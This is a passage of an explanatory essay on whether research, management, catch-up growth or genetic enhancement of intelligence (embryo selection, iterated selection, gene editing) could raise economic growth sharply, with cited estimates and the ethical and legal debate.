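The two models' predictions are hard to tell apart for the first twenty years but very different after sixty. Jones and colleagues tested the models on data from 1890 to 2022, repeatedly using each to forecast productivity ten years ahead from only what was known at the time. They initially gave the constant-percentage model a 90% chance of being the better one. The evidence barely changed that probability until the 1970s, then almost completely reversed it. On average, the constant-percentage model's forecast errors were about one and a half times as large as the other model's. The result held when they let both models change pace at two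 unknown dates.

The constant-amount model also did better in most of the 23 countries with comparable data. Professional forecasters in the United States seem to have implicitly reached a similar view, since their ten-year forecasts from 1992 onward match it.

The amount added to productivity each year has changed only rarely. With productivity in 1890 set at 1, it was about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950, and it has stayed near 0.07 since. The growth rate rose much less, from about 1.5% to 2%, because productivity was already higher by then. Historians connect the change to the large-scale use of several new technologies, including electricity, which factories had taken decades to reorganise around. For the leading economies as a group, Jones and colleagues describe three periods of straight-line growth, from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and since 1930.

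On this view, a new era would begin with another jump in the amount added to productivity each year. For an economy like the American one to grow at 9%, that amount would have to rise about sevenfold, assuming that the workforce grows by 1% a year and firms add machines to match. The jump of the 1930s was about half that size. A single jump would not be enough, because if the yearly amount then stayed constant, productivity would double in 18 years and its growth rate would halve. For faster growth to last, the yearly amount would have to keep rising.

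These results depend on a productivity statistic that Guzey and colleagues distrust, although they too noticed that it has risen in a straight line since 1950. Jones and colleagues do not claim to rule out growth that curves upward slightly, and they leave open why constant gains take ever more research. They estimate that American productivity has roughly quadrupled since 1930, while research effort has risen more than twentyfold. Equal yearly gains in productivity despite that growth in research imply diminishing returns about as steep as the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues measured.

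### Better management

The improvements so far have been in people's knowledge and the things they work with. Managers can also get more output from the same workers and machines, and one experiment measured how much more.

Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan, David McKenzie and John Roberts ran a trial in large textile firms near Mumbai, published in 2013 as *Does Management Matter?* Many of the factories had tools lying on the floor, uncatalogued yarn, and records of defects that nobody analysed. The team randomly chose some plants to receive five months of free consulting, while others got only a one-month assessment. The consultants taught 38 routine practices, such as regular maintenance and daily meetings about quality problems. Productivity in the plants that got the full treatment rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners were opening more plants.

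The gain partly lasted. When Bloom, Mahajan, McKenzie and Roberts returned about nine years after the trial began, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but were still better managed than the comparison group. Michela Giorcelli (2019) found that Italian firms that sent managers to the United States under the Marshall Plan, the postwar American aid programme, did better for at least fifteen years. The benefit to firms that received only American machines soon faded.

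If every firm in the world gained 17% in the same year, the economy would grow by about 20% that year. Doubling output in eight years would take nearly three such gains. The second would be harder than the first, because the first came from consultants teaching methods that good factories elsewhere had used for decades. Once a plant has caught up, further gains require inventing better management, which is research and presumably has diminishing returns of its own.

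The Mumbai firms also had trouble growing. Their owners rarely trusted outsiders with important decisions, and the best predictor of a firm's size was the number of men in the owner's family. Better courts might have let them hire managers without fear of theft. Wealth and institutions could form a loop in this way, with each improvement making the next more profitable. The measured effects are again changes in the level of income. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years, or about 0.7% of extra growth a year over that period.

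### How long catch-up growth lasts

Whole countries have gained far more than 20%. Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik (2005) found more than 80 growth accelerations since the 1950s. They defined an acceleration as eight years in which income per person grew by at least 3.5% a year and at least two percentage points faster than before. Accelerations were common but hard to predict, few lasted, and most economic reforms did not produce one. Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (2014) found that spells in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year lasted a median of nine years, after which growth usually fell back towards the world average.

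The main exceptions were in East Asia. Japan's economy grew by more than 9% a year from the mid-1950s to 1973, and China's grew by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2010, doubling four times. A large economy can therefore build housing, power stations and factories fast enough to pass the lower threshold for a generation, so bottlenecks such as construction time do not rule out 9% growth.

Both countries slowed as they became richer, Japan to around 4% after 1973 and 1% after 1991, and China to about 5% by 2025. This was partly because much of their growth had come from increases in inputs that could not continue. The clearest case is Singapore, which Alwyn Young examined in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995). Between 1966 and 1990, the share of its people with jobs rose from 27% to 51%, and investment rose from 11% of output to about 40%. Singapore could not repeat either increase, and Young calculated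 that its total factor productivity grew by only 0.2% a year. Other economists get higher figures from data on wages and profits, but Young's estimates for South Korea and Taiwan, 1.7% and 2.1%, were not extraordinary either. Jones and colleagues likewise find that productivity in both places rose in nearly a straight line throughout their "miracle" years. China's record is less clear, with a break around 1980 and some acceleration after 2000.

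Catch-up by poorer countries is still the largest known source of fast growth that requires no new inventions. American income per person is about 3.5 times the world average after adjusting for prices. If every poorer country closed the gap together, and background growth stayed at 3%, world output could grow by 9% a year for about 22 years. World growth peaked at only about 5%, in the 1960s, when Japan and much of Europe were catching up at the same time.

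Some of the gain would remain after poorer countries caught up, because richer countries train more researchers. If universal catch-up multiplied the world's research effort by five, then with returns of 0.32, technology would end up about 67% more advanced than otherwise, but only after many decades.

### Offset rather than absent

In all of these cases, actual growth is compared with the earlier rate of 2%. But growth may not have stayed at 2% if nothing had improved, so this may be the wrong comparison.

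If technology had been improving by 2% a year in the 1930s and research effort had then stopped rising, the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured would have cut that rate to 1% within about 16 years and to 0.3% by 2015. In a fuller calculation in 2002, Charles Jones attributed about four fifths of American growth in output per hour between 1950 and 1993 to rising schooling and a growing share of people doing research. On this reading, the loops contributed a great deal to growth, but ideas became harder to find, which offset that contribution. A web post, *Draft for comment*, makes the related point that harder ideas do not imply stagnation, and says that readers outside economics have misunderstood Bloom and colleagues on this.

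The idea equation produces this century-long cancellation of two large forces without any coincidence. American research effort grew by about 4.3% a year. Multiplying that by 0.32 gives 1.4% a year, close to the observed improvement in technology.

Other evidence favours this reading over the view that the loops had no effect, because the inputs to these loops raise output where researchers can isolate their contribution. Fort and colleagues found that firms with faster-growing patent stocks still raised their productivity faster, and the Mumbai trial had a comparison group.

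The loops were also slower than a new era would require. Research effort growing at 4.3% a year multiplies by about three every 25 years, far short of the 110-fold rise needed for 9% economic growth. The twentieth century therefore shows only that loops of that strength were enough to keep growth near 2%, not that every loop through research or human ability must fail to speed it up.

That strength is now fading in the rich countries. Schooling has levelled off, and the share of people in research can't rise forever. By Charles Jones's accounting, growth in output per hour would eventually fall to about a fifth of its post-war rate once both stopped rising, and lower still if populations stopped growing. A new loop would first have to make up that loss, so one that added as much to growth this century as schooling and research did in the last might only keep the growth rate where it is.

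## How far genetic selection and editing could raise human intelligence

IQ scores rose by about seven points per generation in the twentieth century, probably because people's environments changed. Genetic methods would instead change what people inherit. Clinics already offer the weakest method, choosing among a couple's embryos. Breeding several generations of embryos in the laboratory or editing an embryo's DNA in many places would be more powerful, but neither works in humans yet.

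The predictions below are in IQ points. The standard deviation is 15, so about one person in six scores above 115 and one in 44 above 130.

### Polygenic scores

Thousands of genetic variants (places where people's DNA differs, often by a single letter) affect intelligence, almost all of them only slightly. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of all the variants in one genome.

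A score's accuracy is its correlation with the trait, and the square of that correlation is the share of the variation between people that the score explains. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a study by the embryo-testing company Herasight, describes a score that explains 16.4% of the variation in British volunteers' results on a reasoning test, which is an accuracy of about 0.4. Earlier scores explained at most about 10%.

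Part of this accuracy doesn't help in choosing between embryos. Suppose parents with certain variants tend to fill their homes with books. Their children inherit the variants and also read the books, so part of the variants' apparent effect comes from the reading. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction wouldn't help tell them apart. Companies therefore need to test their scores on siblings, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains. Each child inherits a random selection of its parents' variants, so if the score predicts differences between siblings, that is good evidence that the DNA caused them.

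The effect of Herasight's score was 0.355 in 4,642 pairs of British siblings, about an eighth smaller than the 0.406 among unrelated people. A smaller sample of American children gave a similar result. Other scores have shown larger drops within families. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) found a drop of about a fifth, and in recent work on twins, scores for cognitive and educational traits lost roughly half their predictive power within families, while scores for height lost little.

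The British test had only 13 questions, and people who took it twice often got quite different results. After correcting for this noise, Herasight estimates an accuracy of 0.448 within families. The correction is standard, and it makes sense here because parents would be choosing for ability rather than luck on a short test. But Herasight keeps exactly how it calculates its score secret, so nobody outside the company can check the 16.4%. It ran the same tests on a score built from published methods and reports that its main conclusions held.

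Even at an accuracy of 0.448, the sibling with the higher score has the higher IQ only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors collect a woman's eggs and fertilise them in the laboratory. To select among the embryos, a technician removes a few cells from each one, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a company calculates the scores. The doctor then transfers the embryo the parents prefer. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

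expected gain = i × r × 15/√2

Here r is the accuracy of the score, and i is the selection intensity, which is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group exceeds the group's average. Selection intensity depends only on the size of the group and is 1.54 for ten embryos. The last term is 10.6 points rather than 15 because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings, which divides the standard deviation by √2.

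With ten embryos and a score that explains 16% of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 0.4 × 10.6, or about 6.5 IQ points. The table replaces 0.4 with three estimates of the score's accuracy within families: half of 0.4, Herasight's raw figure, and Herasight's figure corrected for noise in the test.

| Embryos | Selection intensity | Gain if r = 0.20 | Gain if r = 0.355 | Gain if r = 0.448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
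| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 15.4 |

Most later work starts from a calculation in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by 11.5 points, and selecting the best of a hundred would raise it by 18.8. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their article, notes that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. In the formula above, this implies a score that explains half of all the variation in IQ, about three times as much as Herasight's. Even with such a score, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

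The newest commercial figures are close to the last column of the table. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, presented a model in September 2026 and says it explains about 19% of the variation within families. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company calculates a difference of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points.

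Most patients would gain much less, because they don't have ten embryos to choose from. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the typical number at around five, and the best of those may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos would have added about three points. When Branwen modelled two groups of real IVF patients and included these losses, the average gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Scores are about twice as accurate now, so similar patients might gain around one point. Young, fertile women who go through several rounds of egg collection would gain more. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates gains of 3 to 7 points for customers of one early company, depending mainly on the number of embryos.

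All of these are predictions. The first baby whose parents had used a polygenic score to choose an embryo was born in 2020, and nobody has compared the abilities of such children with those of a control group. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. The embryo with the highest score also may not be the one that looks healthiest under the microscope, so choosing by score could lower the chance of a birth.

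The effect on a whole population would be smaller still. About 2.6% of American babies born in 2023 were conceived through IVF. If embryo selection had raised their scores by five IQ points, the average for all babies born that year would have risen by 0.13 points. If every American couple picked the best of ten embryos, the average would rise by about six points a generation, which is no faster than test scores rose in the twentieth century.

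There is also little room to improve the method. The variants that researchers can measure seem to account for 33 to 40% of the differences in intelligence, so even with a perfect score based on them, choosing the best of ten embryos would add only about ten points. Creating more embryos has diminishing returns. In the table, using a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, while the cost of making and testing them rises almost a hundredfold.

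### Several generations in a few years

Selection becomes much more powerful when breeders repeat it, because each round starts from the gains of the last. In humans a round normally takes 25 years or more. Carl Shulman suggested in 2009 that a laboratory could avoid the wait. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Test a group of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
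2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make another group of embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains are large enough, then transfer an embryo to a mother.

Shulman and Bostrom supposed that the second step might take six months or less. Five rounds would then take about two and a half years, compared with 125 years for five human generations. They estimated that choosing the best of ten in each round would add less than 65 points in total after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. Those figures again assume a score that explains half the variation. Today's scores are a little over half as accurate, so they would add a little over half as much, and less than that in later rounds for reasons given below.

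If one couple supplied all the DNA, later rounds would cross close relatives and bring harmful recessive variants together. Laboratories would therefore need many donors, and each child would be only distantly related to any of them. Parents who wanted a closer relationship could cross the final embryos with their own eggs or sperm, but would lose about half the gain. Branwen guessed that the first set of embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million, although that cost could be spread across later children.

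The process depends on the second step, in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm in the laboratory from other cells. In 2016 a Japanese team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi did this in mice, producing eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish. Some of the eggs, once fertilized, grew into fertile adults, though only a few percent of the embryos survived to birth.

Human cells have been harder. An ordinary cell has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, while an egg or sperm has one. Meiosis, the cell division that halves the number, also swaps segments between the two copies, so each egg or sperm carries a new mixture. Merrick Pierson Smela, a biologist now at the startup Ovelle Bio, got human stem cells about three quarters of the way through meiosis. As of early 2026, his method was not ready for use in people, and nobody had made usable human eggs or sperm from stem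 cells.

In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov and Paula Amato made eggs in a different way. They removed the nucleus from donated human eggs, put in the nucleus of a skin cell, and got the egg to discard half of the skin cell's chromosomes. They made 82 eggs and fertilised them. About 9% developed for six days, to the stage at which clinics usually transfer embryos, but they had the wrong chromosomes, because the eggs had discarded them at random instead of one from each pair. The researchers thought clinical use was at least a decade away. The technique could one day help infertile women, but it is poorly suited to repeated selection because it uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes and the chromosomes do not swap segments.

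Even a cell with the right chromosomes may not produce a healthy baby. Chemical marks on DNA control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm each need their own pattern. About a hundred human genes normally work only from the mother's copy or only from the father's. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* argues that getting these marks right is now the main obstacle to large genetic changes, a bigger one than improving polygenic scores or producing a chosen genome. Cells grown in the laboratory for many generations also accumulate harmful mutations, so technicians would have to keep sequencing their DNA and discarding damaged cells.

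Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave 2033 as their median date for the first birth from an egg or sperm made from stem cells, according to the EA Forum. People working on the methods expected to start tests in monkeys in the late 2020s. Iterated selection would still be a long way off after a first birth, because it needs the process to work reliably ten times in a row. A less demanding use would come first, in which a woman could have hundreds of eggs made from her own cells and choose among hundreds of embryos, for a gain of perhaps 10 to 12 IQ points.

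A laboratory could also select whole chromosomes. Each of a person's eggs or sperm has some good chromosomes and some poor ones, so an embryo assembled from the best of many would have a far higher polygenic score than any that arose naturally. The chromosomes might already have the right chemical marks if they came from real eggs and sperm, but nobody knows how to move intact chromosomes between cells in this way. Cloning an exceptionally able person would not require a polygenic score, and Branwen estimates that it could add 45 IQ points or more. He thinks hardly anyone will do it, since many countries ban it and few parents would want it.

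### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing could in principle improve an embryo without selection. An editor is a molecule that finds a particular DNA sequence and changes it. The original CRISPR editors cut both strands of the DNA and leave the cell to repair the break. Newer base editors and prime editors rewrite one or a few letters without cutting both strands.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court sent him to prison. After several quiet years, American investors started to fund companies in the field. Origin Genomics, a New York startup run by Cathy Tie, is testing its technology on cells to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, NPR). Preventive,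 a San Francisco company that raised about $30 million in 2025, also says it aims to prevent serious inherited disease. Raising intelligence would take many edits in mostly unknown places, whereas repairing one faulty gene takes a single edit, and doctors often know exactly which letter to change.

Suppose that 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence equally, that each has two equally common versions, and that together they explain 40% of the variance in intelligence. Each copy of the better version would then add about 0.13 IQ points, so replacing two copies of the worse version with two of the better one would add 0.27 points. A hundred such replacements would add about 27 points. A typical person has two copies of the worse version at about 2,500 of the 10,000 places, so many targets would remain after those hundred. Real variants differ in the size of their effects, and starting with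 the largest would add more points per edit.

The best-known published model deals with disease. In *Nature*, Peter Visscher and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of editing about ten genetic variants for each of several common illnesses. The predicted lifetime risk of heart disease and type 2 diabetes fell more than tenfold, though the risk of depression fell much less. A small number of edits can be worthwhile for some diseases because a few variants have large effects, but intelligence has hardly any common variants like that. Visscher and colleagues called the idea speculative and guessed that the technology might be feasible within three decades. In a commentary in the same journal, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell objected that it was unsafe and unproven, and that the predictions were too optimistic.

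One of the main difficulties with editing is that researchers seldom know which variants to change. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a variant with no effect on intelligence can show the same statistical link with it as an influential variant nearby. This does not matter much for choosing embryos, because they inherit the whole block, but editing only the variant with no effect would achieve nothing. If a third of the hundred edits in the example hit variants that affect intelligence, the gain would be 9 points instead of 27. Larger studies, and studies of people with different ancestries, can narrow down the candidates, but this work has barely begun for most variants.

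The other difficulty is that editing can damage the embryo. Dieter Egli and colleagues (2020) used CRISPR to cut a gene that causes blindness in human embryos. About half of the breaks went unrepaired, and those cells lost part or all of a chromosome. Base editors avoid most such losses but can still change the wrong DNA letters. An editor may also act after the embryo has begun to divide, leaving some cells unedited, so the few cells that a clinic tests may not represent the rest. Parents at risk of passing on a fatal disease might accept these dangers for one edit, but even a small risk per edit becomes large over hundreds of edits. If each edit had a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, about 40% of embryos with a hundred edits would be damaged.

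Scientists get around this in animals by editing cells in the laboratory, reading their DNA, and using only those edited correctly. In 2023 the company eGenesis reported pigs with 69 edits, intended as kidney donors for people. Of those edits, 59 disabled copies of the same viral sequence, which is much easier than changing 59 different sequences. The company then cloned the edited cells, a process in which most embryos die. For humans, the alternative would be to turn edited stem cells into eggs or sperm, which brings back the problem of chemical marks. Large-scale editing therefore depends on much the same advance in biology as iterated selection.

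### Would the predicted gains appear in real people?

Researchers have measured how genetic variants affect intelligence among ordinary people. Predictions of gains of 50 or 100 IQ points come from adding up these effects for far more favorable variants than anyone has ever had. Some objections to this extrapolation are stronger than others.

Many variants affect several traits, so a change that raises intelligence may also do harm. Variants associated with longer education are slightly more common in people with autism or anorexia. Herasight looked for such side effects in about 6,000 children of European ancestry and found that those with higher genetic scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more autistic traits. In adult siblings, higher scores were associated with a lower risk of high blood pressure. Branwen adds that parents can avoid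 most bad trade-offs by selecting for a weighted sum of many traits. These arguments are convincing for a gain of five or ten points but weaker for a gain of 60, because nobody in the data has a score anywhere near that high, and a harm that appears only at the extreme would not show up.

The scores also assume that a variant has the same effect whatever other variants a person has. This works well within the normal range, but it may fail far outside it, where head size or the brain's energy supply might set limits. Defenders of strong selection point to farm animals and crops. Modern broiler chickens weigh about four times as much at eight weeks old as those of the 1950s, and maize breeders in Illinois have raised the oil content of their plants far beyond its original range. In both cases the gains continued for decades, although many of the chickens have weak legs and hearts.

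Breeders could also raise each generation to adulthood, measure the results and discard the failures, whereas a laboratory that ran ten rounds of selection on embryos would see no adults until the end. The laboratory's genetic score would also become less accurate with each round, because meiosis breaks up the blocks of DNA that link markers to the variants that matter. Breeders who select by DNA have to update their scores with new measurements for the same reason. In humans, measuring every generation would mean waiting for the children to grow up each time. A laboratory could instead stop after two or three rounds and wait to see how the children turned out. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, which is optimistic about the technology, says its estimates come from simulations of a simplified model and are not exact predictions.

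The meaning of an IQ of 200 is unclear. IQ ranks people against one another, and fewer than one person in ten billion should score that high, so no test can have a reference group for it. Researchers could still measure some abilities directly, such as how many digits a person can repeat backwards. But a prediction of "100 extra points" implies only that someone would probably be more capable than anyone so far, not how much more.

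A more practical problem is that the scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry. Most people in genetic studies have European ancestors, and the blocks of DNA that link markers to influential variants differ between populations. Herasight's score kept 64% of its accuracy among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, though the second figure comes from only 136 children. A gain of 5.8 points would therefore shrink to about 3.7 for an African American couple. Studying more people from these groups should close much of the gap, and there seems to be no biological obstacle to doing so.

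### Law and demand

In the United States, a clinic may legally help parents choose an embryo by its predicted IQ. Professional bodies object, and *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) notes that scientists are divided. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use and that selecting for traits such as intelligence was outside the field's scope. In September 2026 an advertising watchdog told the testing company Nucleus to change or drop several claims, because its evidence did not show that it could identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal, and neither the society's statement nor the watchdog's ruling stops sales. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for listed serious conditions, though patients have obtained their embryos' raw data and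 sent it to American companies.

Editing faces much stricter rules. Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none clearly permitted them. In the United States, a provision that Congress has renewed in its budget laws since 2015 prevents regulators from considering an application for a trial. A company could move to a country without such a law, but recruiting patients, doctors and investors would be harder there. For now, the unsolved biology probably delays editing more than the law does, but that would change if the technology started to work in monkeys.

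The ethical dispute goes beyond safety. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that screening companies push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible advantage that others can't afford. Other critics fear a return of eugenics or less respect for disabled people. Supporters answer that parents already try to give their children advantages, that the choice belongs to parents rather than the state, and that wider access is a better remedy for inequality than a ban.

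It is hard to judge from surveys how quickly people would adopt these methods. In older polls cited on the EA Forum, 13 to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. When Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to imagine that they were already using IVF and that screening was free and safe, 38% said they would probably use it to improve a child's chance of attending a top university, and 28% said the same of editing. Shulman and Bostrom note that IVF was about as unpopular as embryo selection until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply. But IVF still accounts for only a few percent of births in the United States, because it is expensive and unpleasant and most couples don't need it. Eggs made from skin or blood cells would remove the most unpleasant part of IVF.

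## How fast abler or more numerous people could raise growth

If enough parents choose genetic enhancement, some of the enhanced children will become geneticists. They may find better methods to use on the next generation, whose geneticists may do better still. *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* compares this loop to a program that edits its own source code, and suggests that human intelligence could take off this way before anyone builds an AI that can do the same. Another forum essay predicts "doubly exponential" growth, in which the percentage growth rate grows exponentially, though its author admits this is speculative.

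Genetic gains could build on one another because children inherit genes, which gives the loop one advantage over schooling. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that better researchers are unlikely to replace more researchers as a source of lasting growth. Twenty years of education might double what a researcher can do, but the next generation also gets twenty years and ends up no more capable than the last. For education to compound, children whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour.

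### From research ability to growth

Jones estimates that λ/(1 − φ), the multiplier that converts growth in research input into lasting growth in income per person, is about 1/3, close to the earlier estimate of 0.32. This roughly fits the US record. The number of US researchers grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003, so a multiplier of 1/3 predicts growth of 1.1% a year from new ideas. Jones estimates that ideas have contributed about 1% a year since the 1950s.

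If the number of researchers stayed constant but each generation were twice as able as the last, research input would grow by 2.8% a year, adding 0.9 percentage points to growth in income per person. Jones expects American growth to fall from 2% to about 0.3% as schooling and the share of people in research level off. Doubling ability each generation would raise that to only 1.2%.

Raising world growth by 6 points, from 3% to 9% a year, would require research input to grow by 18% a year, or about ninetyfold per generation. Some calculations apply the multiplier before firms add machines to match the better technology, in which case a 25-fold rise per generation would be enough.

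A single doubling of research effort would eventually raise the level of technology by about a quarter, but it would not permanently raise its growth rate. If the doubling at first lifts the growth of technology from 1% to 2% a year, Jones's formula implies that half of the extra growth would be gone after 14 years, when the next generation of enhanced researchers would still be at school.

### What an IQ point is worth

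*The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) matched Finnish conscripts' IQ scores to European patent applications for about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984, including 4,754 inventors. Men with the very highest scores on visual puzzles were five to six times as likely to be inventors as men in the middle. According to VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors*, there would be 183% more inventing if everyone were in the top tenth.

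The average IQ in the top tenth is about 126, so 26 extra points are associated with 2.8 times as much inventing, or one doubling for every 17 or 18 points. At this rate, a ninetyfold rise in research ability corresponds to about 114 IQ points, and each generation would have to gain that much over the last. If every couple picked the best of ten embryos, the gain would be about seven points, and growth would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points.

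IQ seems to have some effect of its own, because the link between IQ and becoming an inventor also holds between brothers raised in the same family. But much of the effect comes through education. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) reports that IQ accounts for 66% of the variation that the main statistical model explains. An earlier draft by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016), *Living the American Dream in Finland*, also included each man's own education, which then accounted for 81.7%, leaving 16.8% for IQ. High scores help people get into science degrees and research jobs, which have limited places. Raising everyone's score would not by itself add places, so the Finnish figures may overstate the effect of enhancing a whole population. They could also understate it, because a count of inventors gives no extra weight to the few who make the most important discoveries.

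Abler people would also do ordinary work better. UnHerd (2018) mentions a controversial study in which countries whose average IQ is 10 points higher have economies twice as large. If the higher IQ caused all of that difference, a gain of about 22 IQ points per generation would add 6 percentage points to annual growth. But richer countries also feed and school their children better, which raises test scores. Scores rose by about 28 points over the twentieth century, which would have made people seven times as rich if every 10 points doubled income. That is about as much as a century of 2% annual growth, so it would leave no contribution from electricity, antibiotics or any other new technology.

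UnHerd points out that even a tenth of the effect, a 10% larger economy for a 10-point rise in IQ, would be a big gain. That figure, about 1% per point, is more believable, but if higher IQ had no other benefit, IQ would have to rise by about 150 points per generation to add 6 percentage points to annual growth.

### Would the loop speed up?

So far the gain per generation is an assumption. The argument for a biological explosion is that this gain rises, because better geneticists find better methods. Suppose the first enhanced generation gains 20 points, research ability doubles with every 17.5 points at any level, and enhancement methods respond to research ability with the same multiplier of 1/3. If we ignore the progress ordinary researchers would make anyway, the second generation gains 26 points, the third 37, the fourth 60 and the fifth 131.

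The loop does speed up, but the fifth generation starts work 125 years after the first enhanced births. If the first gain is seven points, gains of that size take about three centuries. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, reaches a similar conclusion without a model. He expects enhancement from parent to child to take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" and hopes instead that an explosion will come from adults who edit their own genes.

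The five gains add up to 274 IQ points, and nobody knows whether a human brain could support such an increase. *The biological intelligence explosion*, a forum essay that is optimistic about such gains, argues that food is now cheap enough to feed a brain that uses ten times as much energy. A commenter replied that blood supply would be a bigger problem, because such a brain would need about ten times a normal brain's blood flow, or twice what the whole body ordinarily uses.

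Doubly exponential growth requires both this loop and a growth rate proportional to people's ability, which is the idea equation with φ = 1. One doubling of ability would then permanently raise growth from 2% to 4%, and three doublings would raise it to 16%. But American research effort has doubled more than four times since the 1930s, and growth has not risen.

### What a new growth mode would take

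The table shows how much research ability would have to rise on each turn of the loop to add 6 points to growth. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Rise in research ability per turn | Equivalent in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 1/3, 25-year cycle | 90-fold | 114 |
| Multiplier of 0.62 | 11-fold | 61 |
| Multiplier of 1.4 | 2.9-fold | 27 |
| 12-year cycle | 9-fold | 55 |
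| Each IQ point also makes ordinary work 1% more productive | 13-fold | 65 |

The multiplier of 0.62 comes from *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024). They argue that as college education spread in the United States, people of lower ability went into research, and the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Research input, adjusted for ability, therefore grew more slowly than the number of researchers, so each unit of it must have produced more technology than economists thought. Correcting for this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high.

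Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. Researchers who left for other work had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than the average researcher. But the survey that follows individuals covers only recent years, so the estimate for 1960 depends on assumptions about how ability varies in the population. They also note that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark fell substantially when the government expanded enrolment after 2002.

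Erdil and Besiroglu take λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8 from two reviews of published estimates. These values give a multiplier of about 1.4, after allowing for the machines that firms would add, so research ability would only have to triple in each generation. But a low λ also means that technology responds slowly to extra research. If technology was improving by 1% a year at the start, its growth rate would take about 175 years to get halfway to the new level, compared with about ten years in the first row of the table.

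Laboratory breeding could make each gain larger by fitting several rounds of selection into a few years, but it can shorten the cycle only so much because the children still have to grow up before they can improve the method. In the discussion of *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, one commenter suggested that changing the genome could alter how long children take to grow up, but thought that higher intelligence might need a longer childhood.

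A small elite would have to be extremely productive to raise growth much. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, by Jones's count. To double total research effort, 10,000 enhanced people would each have to do the work of 1,000 researchers. At the Finnish rate, each would need an IQ about 175 points above the average researcher's. To add 6 percentage points to growth for one generation, each would have to do the work of about 90,000 researchers, and their successors would have to be 90 times as productive again to sustain that growth. A few people may matter far more to science than patent counts indicate, but an elite of constant size and ability would still raise only the level of technology.

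A single very large gain could raise growth sharply for a time. Suppose every baby in the world born from some year onwards gained 114 points, with no further improvement, and these people gradually replaced today's workers over 45 years. With the table's first and last rows combined, world growth would peak at about 12% some five years after the first of them started work, stay above 9% for about fifteen years, and then decline. If only a tenth of babies gained this much, growth would peak at about 5%. Even a tenth is a generous assumption, since few parents use IVF and cautious ones would wait to see how the first children turned out.

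To start a new growth mode, the gains would have to continue. If abler people improve both research and ordinary work, each generation would have to score about 65 points higher than the last, or about 44 with Ekerdt and Wu's multiplier, and most of the population would have to take part. Some commenters on the forum essays doubt that the loop would run that long, because moderately enhanced people would soon find it easier to build AI than to keep improving brains.

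### More people

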